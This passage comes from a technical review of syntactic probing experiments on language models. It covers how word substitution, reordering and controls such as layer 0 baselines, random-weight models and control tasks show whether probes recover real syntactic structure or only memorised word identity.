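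A likely reason is that pseudowords have no usual role, so the language model must infer a pseudoword's class from its ending and its neighbours before it can infer the sentence's structure.

Sometimes the neighbouring words don't settle the sentence's structure either. *Does BERT really agree?* found a similar problem with real words. BERT often chose the wrong verb form in nonce sentences like "The prisons insist the surprise happens", where "the surprise" could at first be read as the object of "insist". Adding "that" before "the surprise" removed the ambiguity, and BERT then did well. Pseudowords make this ambiguity more common because the model hasn't learned which made-up verbs take objects.

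The studies also handled words split into several tokens differently. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell probed only the first token, which in GPT-2 leaves out the word's ending, while Arps and colleagues averaged all the tokens. This may be why GPT-2 fell below the word-order chain with pseudowords but lost only 3.6 points of UAS on SPUD.

Finally, the frozen probe learned from the vectors of real words, and the vector for the first piece of "drenes" may be unlike any of them, so the probe may misplace the word even if the model has represented its role correctly. Some of the 15.4 points probably come from this mismatch rather than from a loss of syntactic information, but no experiment has measured how many.

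### Later evidence

These results come from BERT-era models, mGPT and older word vectors. No one appears to have directly replicated them on a current large model, though newer studies have tested parts of the question.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on ordinary sentences from the same English treebank, then tested them on 80,000 constructed sentences. These made sense and isolated particular structures, as in "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves". Even with only one phrase between subject and verb, the probes for Mistral-7B parsed the subject and verb wrongly more often than correctly. They made even more errors when the verb did not agree with the subject in number. So an unchanged probe can fail on sentences that make sense, and substitutes that break agreement can lower its score even when the meaning is intact.

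*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used pseudowords without a syntactic probe. It compared language models' performance on grammars based on nested structure, as in real languages, with their performance on artificial grammars based on word position. The models did better on the nested grammars. With pseudowords, this advantage was significantly smaller but still present in every model. Familiar words therefore explain only part of the advantage, which is consistent with the partial losses in the probing experiments.

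## Keeping the probed word and changing its neighbours

Most of the experiments so far replaced words throughout the sentence, so the probed word often changed along with its neighbours. Keeping the probed word and its position fixed while changing its neighbours is the most direct test of reliance on context, because any difference in the word's vector above the embedding layer must then come from the neighbours. The new sentence can also be ordinary English, in which case nonsensical text can't explain a wrong answer.

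### "Love" in three sentences

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* gives the pair "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". Between them, "love" changes from subject to object, but it also moves from the first word to the fourth. We can keep its position fixed by adding words before "love" in the first sentence. We can also add a third sentence in which "love" is a verb. Suppose "love" was usually a noun and a subject in the probe's training text.

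| Sentence | Correct answer | Probe that uses context | Probe that falls back on the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| They say that love is blind | Noun, subject | Noun, subject | Noun, subject |
| Greed can blind love | Noun, object | Noun, object | Noun, subject |
| They will always love dogs | Verb | Verb | Noun, subject |

The first sentence can't tell the two probes apart, because the usual answer happens to be correct. The other two can.

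Uninformative neighbours work less well. If we replace everything except "love" with mask symbols, both probes will probably output "noun, subject", the one that ignores context because it always does and the one that uses context because it has no better evidence. The experimenter would then have to compare probabilities rather than labels. The context-using probe's confidence in "noun" might drop from 99% to 70% while the other probe's stays the same. BERT may also predict some of the missing words from "love" itself.

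With GPT-2, the changed neighbours have to come before the probed word. "Love" is a noun in "Love conquers all" and a verb in "Love thy neighbour", but GPT-2 computes the same vector for the word in both sentences.

### Results for words with two uses

The noun and verb probe of Houghton and colleagues, described earlier, is a version of this test on real sentences. They also ran it on subjects and objects. They used 78 English word forms that each occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that each occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They probed each word separately, with equal numbers of examples of each use, so a probe that relied only on the word itself would be right half the time.

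| Model | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 1.3B | 90% | 80% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 94% | 84% |

Shuffling the labels within each word reduced accuracy to between 50% and 52%. The vectors of a single word therefore differ systematically with its use. However, the words kept their natural positions, and English subjects usually come before objects, so position may explain some of the result for subjects and objects.

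The effect of the neighbours also depends on the probed word. Houghton and colleagues tried to use the preceding word's vector to predict the word-specific part of the difference between two uses of a word, with one linear formula for all words. At the last layer, the formula accounted for only 8% to 21% of that part. An experiment should therefore cover many probed words, because results for "love" may not hold for "walk".

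Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects, as in "The onion chopped the chef", which also moved the probed word. To check whether a noun's rough position was enough to identify its role, they trained and tested probes on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Accuracy was close to chance for nouns in unexpected roles but stayed well above chance at every layer for nouns in expected roles, where the word itself still indicated the role. The earlier success on swapped sentences therefore depended on exact word order, not just on whether a noun came early or late.

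How easily a probe can rely on the word itself rather than its context probably varies by layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify a token most accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovers before falling again near the end. A fixed-word test at only one layer could therefore be misleading about the whole model.

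### Changing a single neighbour

*Spying on your neighbors* comes closest to the ideal design. It uses five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and "The lawyers questioned the judge", and uses a probe to predict whether the subject is singular or plural from the vector for "questioned" alone. The verb has the same form in both sentences, so any information about the subject's number must come from context.

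Probes on BERT recovered the subject's number very accurately from every word in the sentence, but recovered its gender (as in "waiter" and "waitress") only about 75% of the time from words other than the subject. Probes on GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, were at chance on words before the subject and nearly perfect on words after it. Probes on fixed word vectors were at chance on every word except the subject. These two chance results confirm that the sentences contained no unintended clues.

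The pattern largely held when the researchers put more words between subject and object, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". But the probes did much worse when they had to pick the exact subject from 30 candidates. A vector seems to contain more information about the properties of nearby words than about which words they are.

### How much a vector adds about the other words

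Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Probing*, measured contextual information without training a probe. They used the ability of masked models to fill in missing words. For the sentence "Buddy chased Cookie", the method works as follows:

1. Run the full sentence through the model and save the vector for "Buddy" at every layer.
2. Run "Buddy" followed by two mask symbols, and overwrite its vector at each layer with the saved one.
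3. Record the probability p that the model gives to "chased" in the second position.
4. Run a sequence of masks without any position information, and record the probability q of "chased" there.

The score is the log odds ratio:

ln [ (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) ]

For example, if the saved vector raises the probability of "chased" from 0.1% to 1%, the score is about 2.3. A score of zero means the vector did not change the probability.

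Kim and colleagues applied this to every pair of tokens in 10,000 sentences, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The score was higher for tokens joined by a dependency link than for unrelated tokens. It also fell as the tokens got farther apart in the sentence, most sharply between distances of one and two tokens. In BERT, the score fell steadily with distance in the syntax tree. In the other two models, it fell at first but rose slightly at long tree distances. Words that are close in the tree also tend to be close in the sentence, and they report the two effects separately, so the results don't show how much syntax contributes by itself.

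They then split the gain into parts by giving the model less information about "Buddy". In one version, they supplied only the word's ordinary input vector and position, which the model processed among the masks. Comparing this version with the full one is a fixed-word test, because the word and its position are the same in both and only the full version uses a vector computed with the real neighbours.

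The real neighbours added surprisingly little. In BERT, they raised the score for some kinds of token pair, but only by about 0.1, compared with total scores of roughly 7 to 10. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, they made no difference or lowered the score. Most of the gain came from the word's input vector and from position. In common pairs such as "United States", for example, "States" already makes "United" likely, so the model can predict the neighbour without any information from the original sentence.

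This result is a reason for caution about inferring contextual information from a vector's ability to predict nearby words, but it is weak evidence that the vector contains little information about its neighbours. Kim and colleagues point out that the models were never trained on transplanted vectors, which may have added noise. The score also depends on recovering exact words. The vector for "questioned" could clearly encode that its subject is plural and still do little to raise the probability of "lawyers" in particular.

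### How far the relevant context extends

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, rearranged sentences from the Penn Treebank and measured how far the vectors moved. Their measure of distortion at a given layer is

‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

Z contains the original vectors for the sentence's T words, each made up of d numbers put on a common scale. Z̃ contains the vectors for the rearranged sentence, and P⁻¹ restores the original order, so the formula compares each word's new vector with its old one. The result is 0 if the vectors don't change and about 1.4 if the new vectors are unrelated to the old ones.

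The first experiment split sentences into groups of one to seven words and shuffled the groups. With groups of two, "I prefer the morning flight through Denver" might become "flight through I prefer Denver the morning". Larger groups keep more nearby words together. Shuffling small groups distorted BERT's vectors from the early layers on, while shuffling large groups had little effect until the deeper layers. Early layers therefore depend mainly on nearby words, and later layers draw on longer stretches of text.

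Swapping two complete phrases distorted the vectors less than swapping two stretches of the same lengths that weren't phrases. This was also true for words outside the swap. That result is the closest to a test that keeps the probed word fixed, although some of those words may have changed position if the two phrases differed in length.

When Alleman and colleagues swapped two adjacent words, the distortion grew with the distance between them in the phrase-structure tree. For instance, swapping "the" and "morning" stays inside a noun phrase, while swapping "I" and "prefer" crosses a phrase boundary. This trend remained after they accounted for how often the two words occur together. In untrained networks, the distortion was about the same for every layer and every kind of swap, so the pattern comes from training.

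These results affect which layers to probe. If the changed neighbour is ten words away, an early layer may show almost no effect even though a later layer shows one.

### Damage to text hundreds of words away

Another well-known experiment seems to suggest that context hardly matters. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, report that several severe changes to distant text removed less than 15% of the usable information in it. They trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch on Wikipedia articles, damaging a block of 512 tokens and leaving the text after it intact. They then measured how well the models predicted the intact text. If L is the average prediction loss, the share of information removed is

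(L with damaged block − L with intact block) / (L without block − L with intact block)

The effect depends on the type of damage and on how far away the predicted tokens are.

| Change to the block | Removed, predicting the next 256 tokens | Removed, predicting the 256 after that |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
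| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Use earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed only 13% of the information for the nearer tokens. For the farther ones, keeping only content words slightly improved prediction. O'Connor and Andreas think this is because it reduced overfitting.

These results do not show that a model can do without the syntax of the sentence it is processing. For most of the predicted tokens, the sentence up to that point was intact, as were many sentences before it. In the second column of results, at least 256 undamaged tokens separated the block from the token being predicted. O'Connor and Andreas note that their experiments do not measure how models handle syntax within a sentence.

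The differences are also small. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so losing 15% of that benefit would shrink the reduction by about 0.6 percentage points. Distant text mostly helps a model predict which words will appear, and a list of nouns may do that nearly as well as full sentences.

O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each type of damage, so the models could also adapt to it. When they instead gave damaged text to a model trained on ordinary articles, deleting words by part of speech hurt prediction much more. Corruption before probing is like this second experiment because the language model stays frozen.

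### Why a changed vector is not enough

Measuring how far a word's vector moves when its neighbours change can't replace the probe, because almost any change of neighbours moves the vector. For example, "love" has different vectors in "They say that love is blind" and "They know that love is cruel", although it is a noun and a subject in both. This fits the earlier figures from Houghton and colleagues, in which context accounted for most of the variation between tokens and grammatical class for very little.

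A probe responds to only some of these changes. Suppose that new neighbours change the vectors of words i and j by Δᵢ and Δⱼ. A structural probe then predicts the distance

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ + Δᵢ − Δⱼ)‖²

If both vectors shift by the same amount, for instance because the topic is different, the changes cancel and the predicted distance stays the same. The map B removes other changes. If B maps BERT-base's 768 dimensions into 64, at least 704 independent directions have no effect on the predicted distance. Only about 8% of the squared length of a change in a random direction would lie in the directions the probe can use.

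Alleman and colleagues tested this connection on 600 sentences. They trained linear probes on ordinary text, swapped adjacent words, and measured the fall in the log probability that the probes gave the correct answer. For part of speech, larger distortion of the vectors was only weakly related to a larger fall. For the label two levels above a word in the phrase-structure tree, the two were related only when the swap crossed a phrase boundary. For distances in the tree, they were related for every kind of swap, most strongly when the swapped words were far apart in the tree. The same amount of distortion can therefore come with a large loss for one syntactic property and almost none for another.

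An experimenter can separate the two by preparing two sets of new neighbours for each probed word. One set keeps the correct label, as in "They know that love is cruel", and the other changes it, as in "They will always love dogs". If the vector moves about as far in both cases but the probe's answer changes only in the second, the answer depends on how the sentence uses the word. If the answer changes about as often in both, the probe is reacting to new neighbours in general.

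## Comparing the trees before and after corruption

The average UUAS can stay the same even when the predicted trees change, for example if corruption breaks one correct link and repairs another. An experimenter who saves every predicted tree can compare the trees from before and after corruption link by link.

### A seven-word example

Replacing two words in "The chef near the window sings loudly" with others of the same class gives "The spoon near the window melts loudly", which has the same correct tree. The table shows two invented probe outputs, with each link named by the original words. On the clean sentence, the probe links the verb "sings" to the noun beside it, "window", a common error in the tests by Diego-Simón and colleagues.

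| Link | Distance in words | Correct tree | Probe, clean input | Probe, corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The – chef | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| chef – sings | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| chef – window | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| near – window | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the – window | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| sings – loudly | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| window – sings | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| chef – near | 1 | No | No | Yes |

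Both probe trees contain five of the six correct links, so UUAS is 83% before and after corruption. But they share only four links, so their agreement with each other is 67%.

Suppose instead the probe had linked each corrupted word to the next. This chain also shares four links with the clean tree, but only three of its links are correct, so its UUAS is 50%. The two outputs agree equally well with the clean tree, but their accuracy differs by 33 percentage points.

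In general, if UUAS is u on clean text and v on corrupted text, the share of links that the two sets of trees have in common lies between

max(0, u + v − 1) and 1 − |u − v|

For a probe that scores 82.5% on both texts, the range is 65% to 100%, so up to 35% of the links could have changed without affecting the average. A simple remedy is to keep separate counts of the correct links that the probe gained and those it lost. In the example, it gained one and lost one.

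### What each comparison can answer

Comparing the corrupted tree with the correct one measures how much of the original structure the probe still recovers. Comparing the corrupted tree with the clean one measures how much the output depended on the replaced words. The second comparison needs no correct tree, so it also works after arbitrary replacement.

Parser researchers have long used it for this reason. Kakkonen (2008), in *Robustness Evaluation of Two CCG, a PCFG and a Link Grammar Parsers*, misspelled one to three words per sentence and counted how often each parser's output stayed the same. The best parser overall kept all its links in 73% of sentences with one misspelling and 40% of those with three. When the labels had to match too, the figures were 61% and 15%. Another parser kept its links in 71% of sentences with one misspelling, but both links and labels in only 29%. Labels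 can therefore change while links stay the same, although probes on the SPUD sentences lost more points on links.

Measuring agreement with the clean tree rewards any output that never changes, even if it is wrong. A rule that always links neighbouring words would score 100%. Hashemi and Hwa (2016), in *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences*, instead call a parser robust if its tree closely resembles the correct analysis of the intended sentence. That definition works for misspellings but not for a sentence about a melting spoon, which has no intended original.

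*Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) describes a way to evaluate the parse of an ungrammatical sentence that has several possible corrections. The method compares the sentence's parse with the parse of each correction and keeps the best match. If a pseudoword sentence has several plausible trees, an experimenter could similarly compare its parse with each tree and keep the best match, provided the clean sentences are scored the same way.

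If the experimenter retrains the probe on corrupted text, some links will change just because the probe is different. The agreement between two runs on the same text, which was 96.3 F1 in the 2022 phrase-structure experiment, is then a better reference point than 100%.

### Breakdowns to report

Each breakdown should include the number of links in every group and the scores on both clean and corrupted text.

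| Breakdown | Groups | What a concentrated loss may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Subject, object, determiner and so on | The probe used particular words for that relation, or the substitutes fit it badly |
| Distance | Adjacent words, two apart, three to five, six or more | If long links suffer most, the probe may have fallen back on proximity |
| Depth | Links from the head to the root, compared at equal distances | The probe needed the original words to follow nested structure |
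| Words replaced | Neither, one or both | If links with neither word replaced suffer, the effect came through the rest of the sentence |
| Layer | Every layer, with clean and corrupted curves together | If the corrupted curve rises later, the model needs more layers to build the structure |

In the example, the probe kept both links with neither word replaced. It lost one of the three links with one word replaced and gained the only link with both words replaced.

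The untouched links need careful interpretation because a link can disappear from the spanning tree even when the predicted distance between its two words stays the same. For example, if corruption moves both "near" and "window" closer to "spoon" than they are to each other, the algorithm drops the link between "near" and "window". Saving the predicted distances along with the trees lets researchers distinguish such cases from a change in the pair itself.

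### By relation

Vigneaux and colleagues, in a study from August 2026, scored each relation with the undirected attachment score by label (UASL):

UASL(r) = correct links of relation r that the probe found / all correct links of relation r

UUAS is the average of these scores, weighted by how often each relation occurs, so it mostly reflects a few common relations. In the part of the Penn Treebank used for development, prepositions, objects of prepositions, determiners, noun compounds and subjects make up half of the 33,686 links, while adverbial clauses make up 0.9%. If corruption destroyed every adverbial-clause link and changed nothing else, UUAS would fall by less than one percentage point.

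They fitted a regression for each of five models to explain the differences between relations. The table shows the regression coefficients converted into points of UASL. Head diversity is an entropy, in bits, that counts similar head words as less diverse than dissimilar ones.

| Model | Best UUAS | Effect of doubling a relation's typical distance | Effect of one more bit of head diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
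| BERT-base | 81.5% | −17.5 | −8.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8% | −15.7 | −6.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3% | −13.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6% | −15.1 | −7.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2% | −15.0 | −5.6 |

The pattern is consistent across models of very different sizes and designs, but it disappeared in a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. That model's best UUAS was 9.3%, about what random links would give in a 20-word sentence, and the same predictors explained only 20% of the variation between relations. So the pattern isn't just a by-product of the treebank or the scoring method.

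Vigneaux and colleagues did not replace any words, but their results suggest a test. Fixed expressions such as "up to" in "up to 40 cookies" are among the relations that probes recover best. If the probe recognises them by their particular words, replacing those words should lower its score far more than it would for a relation whose heads already vary widely. The development set has only 51 links of this kind, so each one changes the score by about two percentage points. The researchers also trained only one probe per layer of each model, so the study doesn't show how much the scores for rare relations vary between training runs.

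### By distance, depth and surprisal

Diego-Simón and colleagues checked whether their probes found each correct link in ordinary sentences, and compared the results with three properties of the link. These were the distance between its words, the depth of its head in the tree, and the surprisal of each word. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

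Accuracy fell with distance and depth, while surprisal made little difference. At a depth of ten, the trained probe did about as well as simple distances between the model's raw vectors. Distance and depth were also the most useful features for a classifier trained to predict which links the probe would find.

Their constructed sentences help separate the effect of depth from that of distance. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", the inner subject and verb, "fox chases", are adjacent. Adding more nested clauses pushes the innermost pair deeper without moving its words apart, but the probe's accuracy on that pair fell. Within a nested sentence, however, the probe did better on inner pairs than on outer ones, because the inner words are closer together. A breakdown by depth alone can therefore show the wrong trend, so it should compare links of equal length.

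Same-class replacement preserves distance and depth and mainly makes the words less predictable. If surprisal hardly matters, the probe's score should drop only slightly, and by about the same amount for short and long links. The size of the drop fits this prediction on SPUD sentences, where it is small on average, but not on pseudowords, where it is 15 points. A drop that grew with link length would suggest that the original words had helped the probe most on long links, where it could not rely on proximity.

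Natural surprisal is a much weaker test than replacement, because even a surprising word in a real sentence usually fits with the other words. Surprisal also ignores the words that follow, and those words may make sense of an odd one. Surprising words in real text also usually have predictable neighbours, whereas replacing two thirds of the words leaves few familiar combinations anywhere in the sentence.

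The researchers also did not assign surprisal at random. Names and rare nouns tend to be surprising, and they take part in different relations from words like "the". In the constructed sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was, so combining the two could hide both effects.

### By layer

Different links can appear at different depths in the model. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained structural probes on 40,000 single-clause sentences and calculated an expected layer for each part of the tree:

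E = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)] / [S(L) − S(0)]

S(ℓ) is the UUAS for that part when the probe can use layers 0 to ℓ, and L is the last layer. In BERT, links inside small phrases appeared in lower layers than links to the main verb. In GPT-2, both appeared in about the same layers.

This measure can detect a change that the best score does not. Suppose UUAS on a clean sentence rises by 10 points at layer 3 and 30 points at layer 5, so E is 4.5. If the same gains come at layers 5 and 7 on corrupted text, E is 6.5, although the final score is identical. An experimenter who probed only layer 5 would see a large drop in UUAS and might conclude that the model never recovered the structure.

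### Spotting a probe that links neighbours

When a probe can't use the words, it may default to linking adjacent ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this partly to training, because a large share of the links in the training data join adjacent words. The seven-word example shows what this pattern looks like.

| Tree | Adjacent links in the tree | Correct adjacent links found | Correct longer links found |
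|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Probe, clean input | 4 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Probe, corrupted input | 4 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Chain of neighbours | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Accuracy on adjacent links is perfect in every row, so it can't reveal the fallback. A rise in the share of adjacent links together with a loss of longer ones would suggest it. The corrupted tree in the example shows neither change, even though its one error joins two neighbours.

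Another check is to score the probe's trees against the chain. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* for models trained on Dutch recordings, and concluded that the models' UUAS scores reflected some syntax as well as word order. Even a perfect parser would match the chain on 48.9% of links in the Penn Treebank, so the test is whether the match rises after corruption.

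The substitutes can also make the error more likely. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes did worse when the noun beside the verb had the same number as the subject. A substitute that changes "cats" to "cat" could therefore lead a probe to attach the verb to the wrong noun, even though neither the subject nor the verb has changed.

### Reordering words instead of replacing them

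Reordering keeps the words and changes their positions, whereas replacement does the opposite. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, tested it in English, Swedish and Russian, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each combination of language and method:

- **Within phrases:** "He did not go to school yesterday" becomes "He did not go school to yesterday".
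- **Whole clauses:** "He manages to tell her that she has been resurrected" becomes "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her".
- **All words:** "She wanted to go to London" becomes "Wanted London go she to to".

Taktasheva and colleagues used mBERT and the encoder of mBART, a multilingual model trained to fill in missing text and put shuffled sentences back in order. They built trees without training a probe, using two methods. The first used the model's attention weights. The second, from *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), measures how strongly each word affects the model's prediction of another.

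For both models, reordering phrases or clauses changed UUAS very little, while shuffling all the words changed it more. mBART was generally less affected than mBERT, perhaps because of how it was trained. In Russian, which has the freest word order of the three languages, fewer parts of the attention mechanism responded to the changes.

However, they measured the change as a difference between two UUAS scores, so the trees could differ even when the scores were close. In one Swedish example, the original and reordered sentences both scored 0.86, which is high enough that most of the links must match. Typical scores were far lower. For the clause test, the attention method scored only 20% to 21% in all three languages, and two trees that are each 20% correct might have no links in common.

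The low scores also weaken another of their conclusions, that the models barely use position to build syntax trees. Replacing the position vectors with random numbers or zeros only slightly changed the attention-based scores, but the trees had so few correct links to begin with that these scores had little room to fall. The scores may be low partly because of the reference trees. Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, found major discrepancies between the trees that perturbed masking extracts from BERT and those of Universal Dependencies. Comparing the original and reordered trees directly would avoid relying on the Universal Dependencies format.

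Reordering also changes how many correct links join neighbouring words. In "He did not go to school yesterday", two of the six do. Swapping "to" and "school" puts "go" next to "school", which raises the chain's score to three of six. A probe biased towards neighbours could therefore score higher on the ungrammatical version. Shuffling every word has the opposite effect. In an 11-word sentence, about the average length in the English shuffling test, two linked words have only a 2/11 (18%) chance of ending up side by side.

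A probe's score may stay stable after reordering because of the words themselves, or after replacement because of their positions. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can make four versions of each sentence: the original, one reordered, one with words replaced, and one with both changes. If the score stays stable after either change alone but drops sharply after both, either the words or their positions were enough for the probe.

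## Controls for memorised words

Same-class substitutes have their own usual grammatical roles, so a probe can still score well just by recognising words. Experimenters therefore need to know how well a probe does with little or no contextual information. Five controls help to measure this.

| Control | What the probe has to work with | What the control checks |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | The word and, in BERT and GPT-2, its position | Whether the word alone explains the score |
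| Random layers above trained word vectors | Trained word vectors, mixed by an untrained network | Whether any mixing of the words would do |
| All weights random | An arbitrary vector for each word | Whether the probe can learn the task without a trained model |
| Control task | The real representations, with random labels to predict | How easily the probe can memorise words |
| Conditional probe | The word's layer 0 vector alongside its representation | Whether the representation adds anything to the word |

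### What the embedding layer gives away

For the SPUD experiments, Arps and colleagues also trained their dependency probe on mBERT's embedding layer. It predicted the correct label for 65% (English) to 75% (German) of words, but the correct head for only 43% (Arabic) to 50% (German). Its label accuracy was 75% to 81% of that achieved by the probe on mBERT's middle layers, and its head accuracy was 59% to 69%.

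A word's label is easier to guess from the word alone than its head is, so a high label score is much weaker evidence of contextual information than a high score on links.

In Arabic, mGPT lost more of its lead over the embedding-layer baseline on nonce sentences than mBERT did. mGPT's LAS was 23.5 points above the baseline on original sentences and 15.9 points above it on nonce sentences, so its lead shrank by about a third. mBERT's lead fell only from 25.6 to 23.2 points. The mGPT comparison is rough because the baseline uses mBERT's word vectors rather than mGPT's own.

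Layer 0 probes are still used on newer models. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had yet to write. The layer 0 probe did far worse than a probe on all layers, so the current token alone could not explain the all-layer probe's performance. By contrast, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read properties of a word's spelling largely from its token embedding. Comparing probes with word-only baselines ruled out conclusions that a simpler analysis would have supported.

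### Two ways to randomise a model

A layer 0 probe shows what information is available before the model combines information from different words. To test whether the model has to learn how to combine it, Arps and colleagues built two versions of mBERT with random weights. One kept the trained word vectors and had random weights in all its layers, like the randomised BERT in their 2022 experiment. In the other, all the weights were random, including the word vectors. The table shows the probes' accuracy on original sentences.

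| Language | Labels: layer 0 | Labels: random layers | Labels: all random | Heads: layer 0 | Heads: random layers | Heads: all random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 66.1 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 43.3 | 31.0 | 38.9 |
| English | 65.4 | 66.4 | 58.4 | 45.6 | 41.9 | 37.8 |
| French | 70.6 | 70.9 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| German | 74.6 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 39.6 |
| Russian | 71.3 | 71.0 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 36.1 |

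The probe labels 58% of English words correctly even when all the language model's weights are random. A random model has learned nothing about English, but it still gives each word its own vector, so the probe can memorise which label usually goes with each word. Much of the 58% accuracy probably comes from what the probe itself learned.

The gap between the two untrained models measures what the trained word vectors contribute. In English, it is 8.0 points for labels and 4.1 for heads. Trained vectors place similar words close together, which may help the probe with words it rarely or never saw in training. In Arabic, however, the fully random model does better on heads. The paper's tables show this clearly, although its text reverses the comparison for heads.

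The gap between the real mBERT and the version with random layers measures what the trained layers contribute, because both start from the same word vectors. In English, the gap is 20.7 points for labels and 32.3 for heads.

Random mixing hardly changes the label scores relative to layer 0, but it lowers the scores for heads in every language. For links in BERT-style models, layer 0 is therefore the harder baseline to beat. In ELMo, the randomly mixed vectors were the harder baseline, because mixing the word-only vectors with an untrained recurrent layer more than doubled UUAS. This is probably because ELMo's word-only vectors don't encode position, so even a random recurrent layer adds information about word order, which BERT has from the start. The safest approach is to run both controls and compare the real model with whichever scores higher.

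Most of the baselines lose little accuracy on nonce sentences. Arps and colleagues attribute this partly to the baselines' low starting scores, but the German results don't fit that explanation. In German, the probe on the fully random model started from the lowest score, yet it lost 6.0 points on labels, compared with 2.8 at layer 0 and 1.7 in mBERT's middle layers. The probe may have memorised individual words and so had trouble with substitutes that were rare in its training text.

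### Random labels for every word

The baselines so far change the representations. A control task keeps them and changes what the probe has to predict. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built one for part-of-speech tagging as follows:

1. Take every distinct word in the corpus and draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags for it at random, with common tags drawn more often.
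2. Give the word that tag everywhere it occurs, whatever the sentence. "Love" might be a preposition throughout.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same representations to predict these random tags.

The tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. For words that don't occur in the training text, it can only guess. For dependency links, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

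Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang used it to compare the two contextual layers of ELMo, and an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's word-only vectors. These are the results for a linear probe on part-of-speech tagging:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
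| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, but this may be because word identity is easier to access at layer 1. Out of 1,000 words, the probe gets 6 fewer real tags right at layer 2 and 60 fewer random ones, so words are much harder to recognise there. Layer 2 is also only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher.

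Layer 2's higher selectivity does not prove that it represents parts of speech better. Selectivity depends on how well a probe can memorise words when it has to, and the probe for the real task may not have memorised them. Selectivity also doesn't divide the 97.2% accuracy into 71.2 points from memorisation and 26.0 points from grammar.

For links, the two layers have almost the same selectivity with a simple probe, 6.7 and 6.2. The untrained network has a selectivity of −4.3, which means the random behaviours were easier to learn than the real links. Selectivity is therefore comparable only between probes on the same task.

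The choice of probe matters more than the choice of layer. On layer 1 of ELMo, a non-linear probe with 1,000 hidden units tagged 97.3% of words correctly, barely more than the linear probe, but it also learned 92.8% of the random tags, giving it a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting it to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Checking selectivity matters most for large probes like those of La Malfa and colleagues.

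The more flexible, non-linear probe also often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", whereas the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe separately detected that the word was part of a name and that it looked plural, then combined the two itself. A flexible probe might do the same with the endings of pseudowords, which would make it look as if the language model had computed the grammar.

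Control tasks also miss one kind of lexical cue. A probe can learn a rule for a group of words with similar vectors, for example that words like "publishing" and "snaking" tend to modify nouns. Random labels break up such groups, so the control score doesn't show how much such a rule helps. Selectivity therefore can't replace a layer 0 probe, which does show this.

Pseudowords limit what a probe can gain from memorisation. None of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's pseudowords occurred in the probes' training sentences, so the probes couldn't rely on memorised labels for whole words, although they could still use familiar endings.

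### How long a word stays readable

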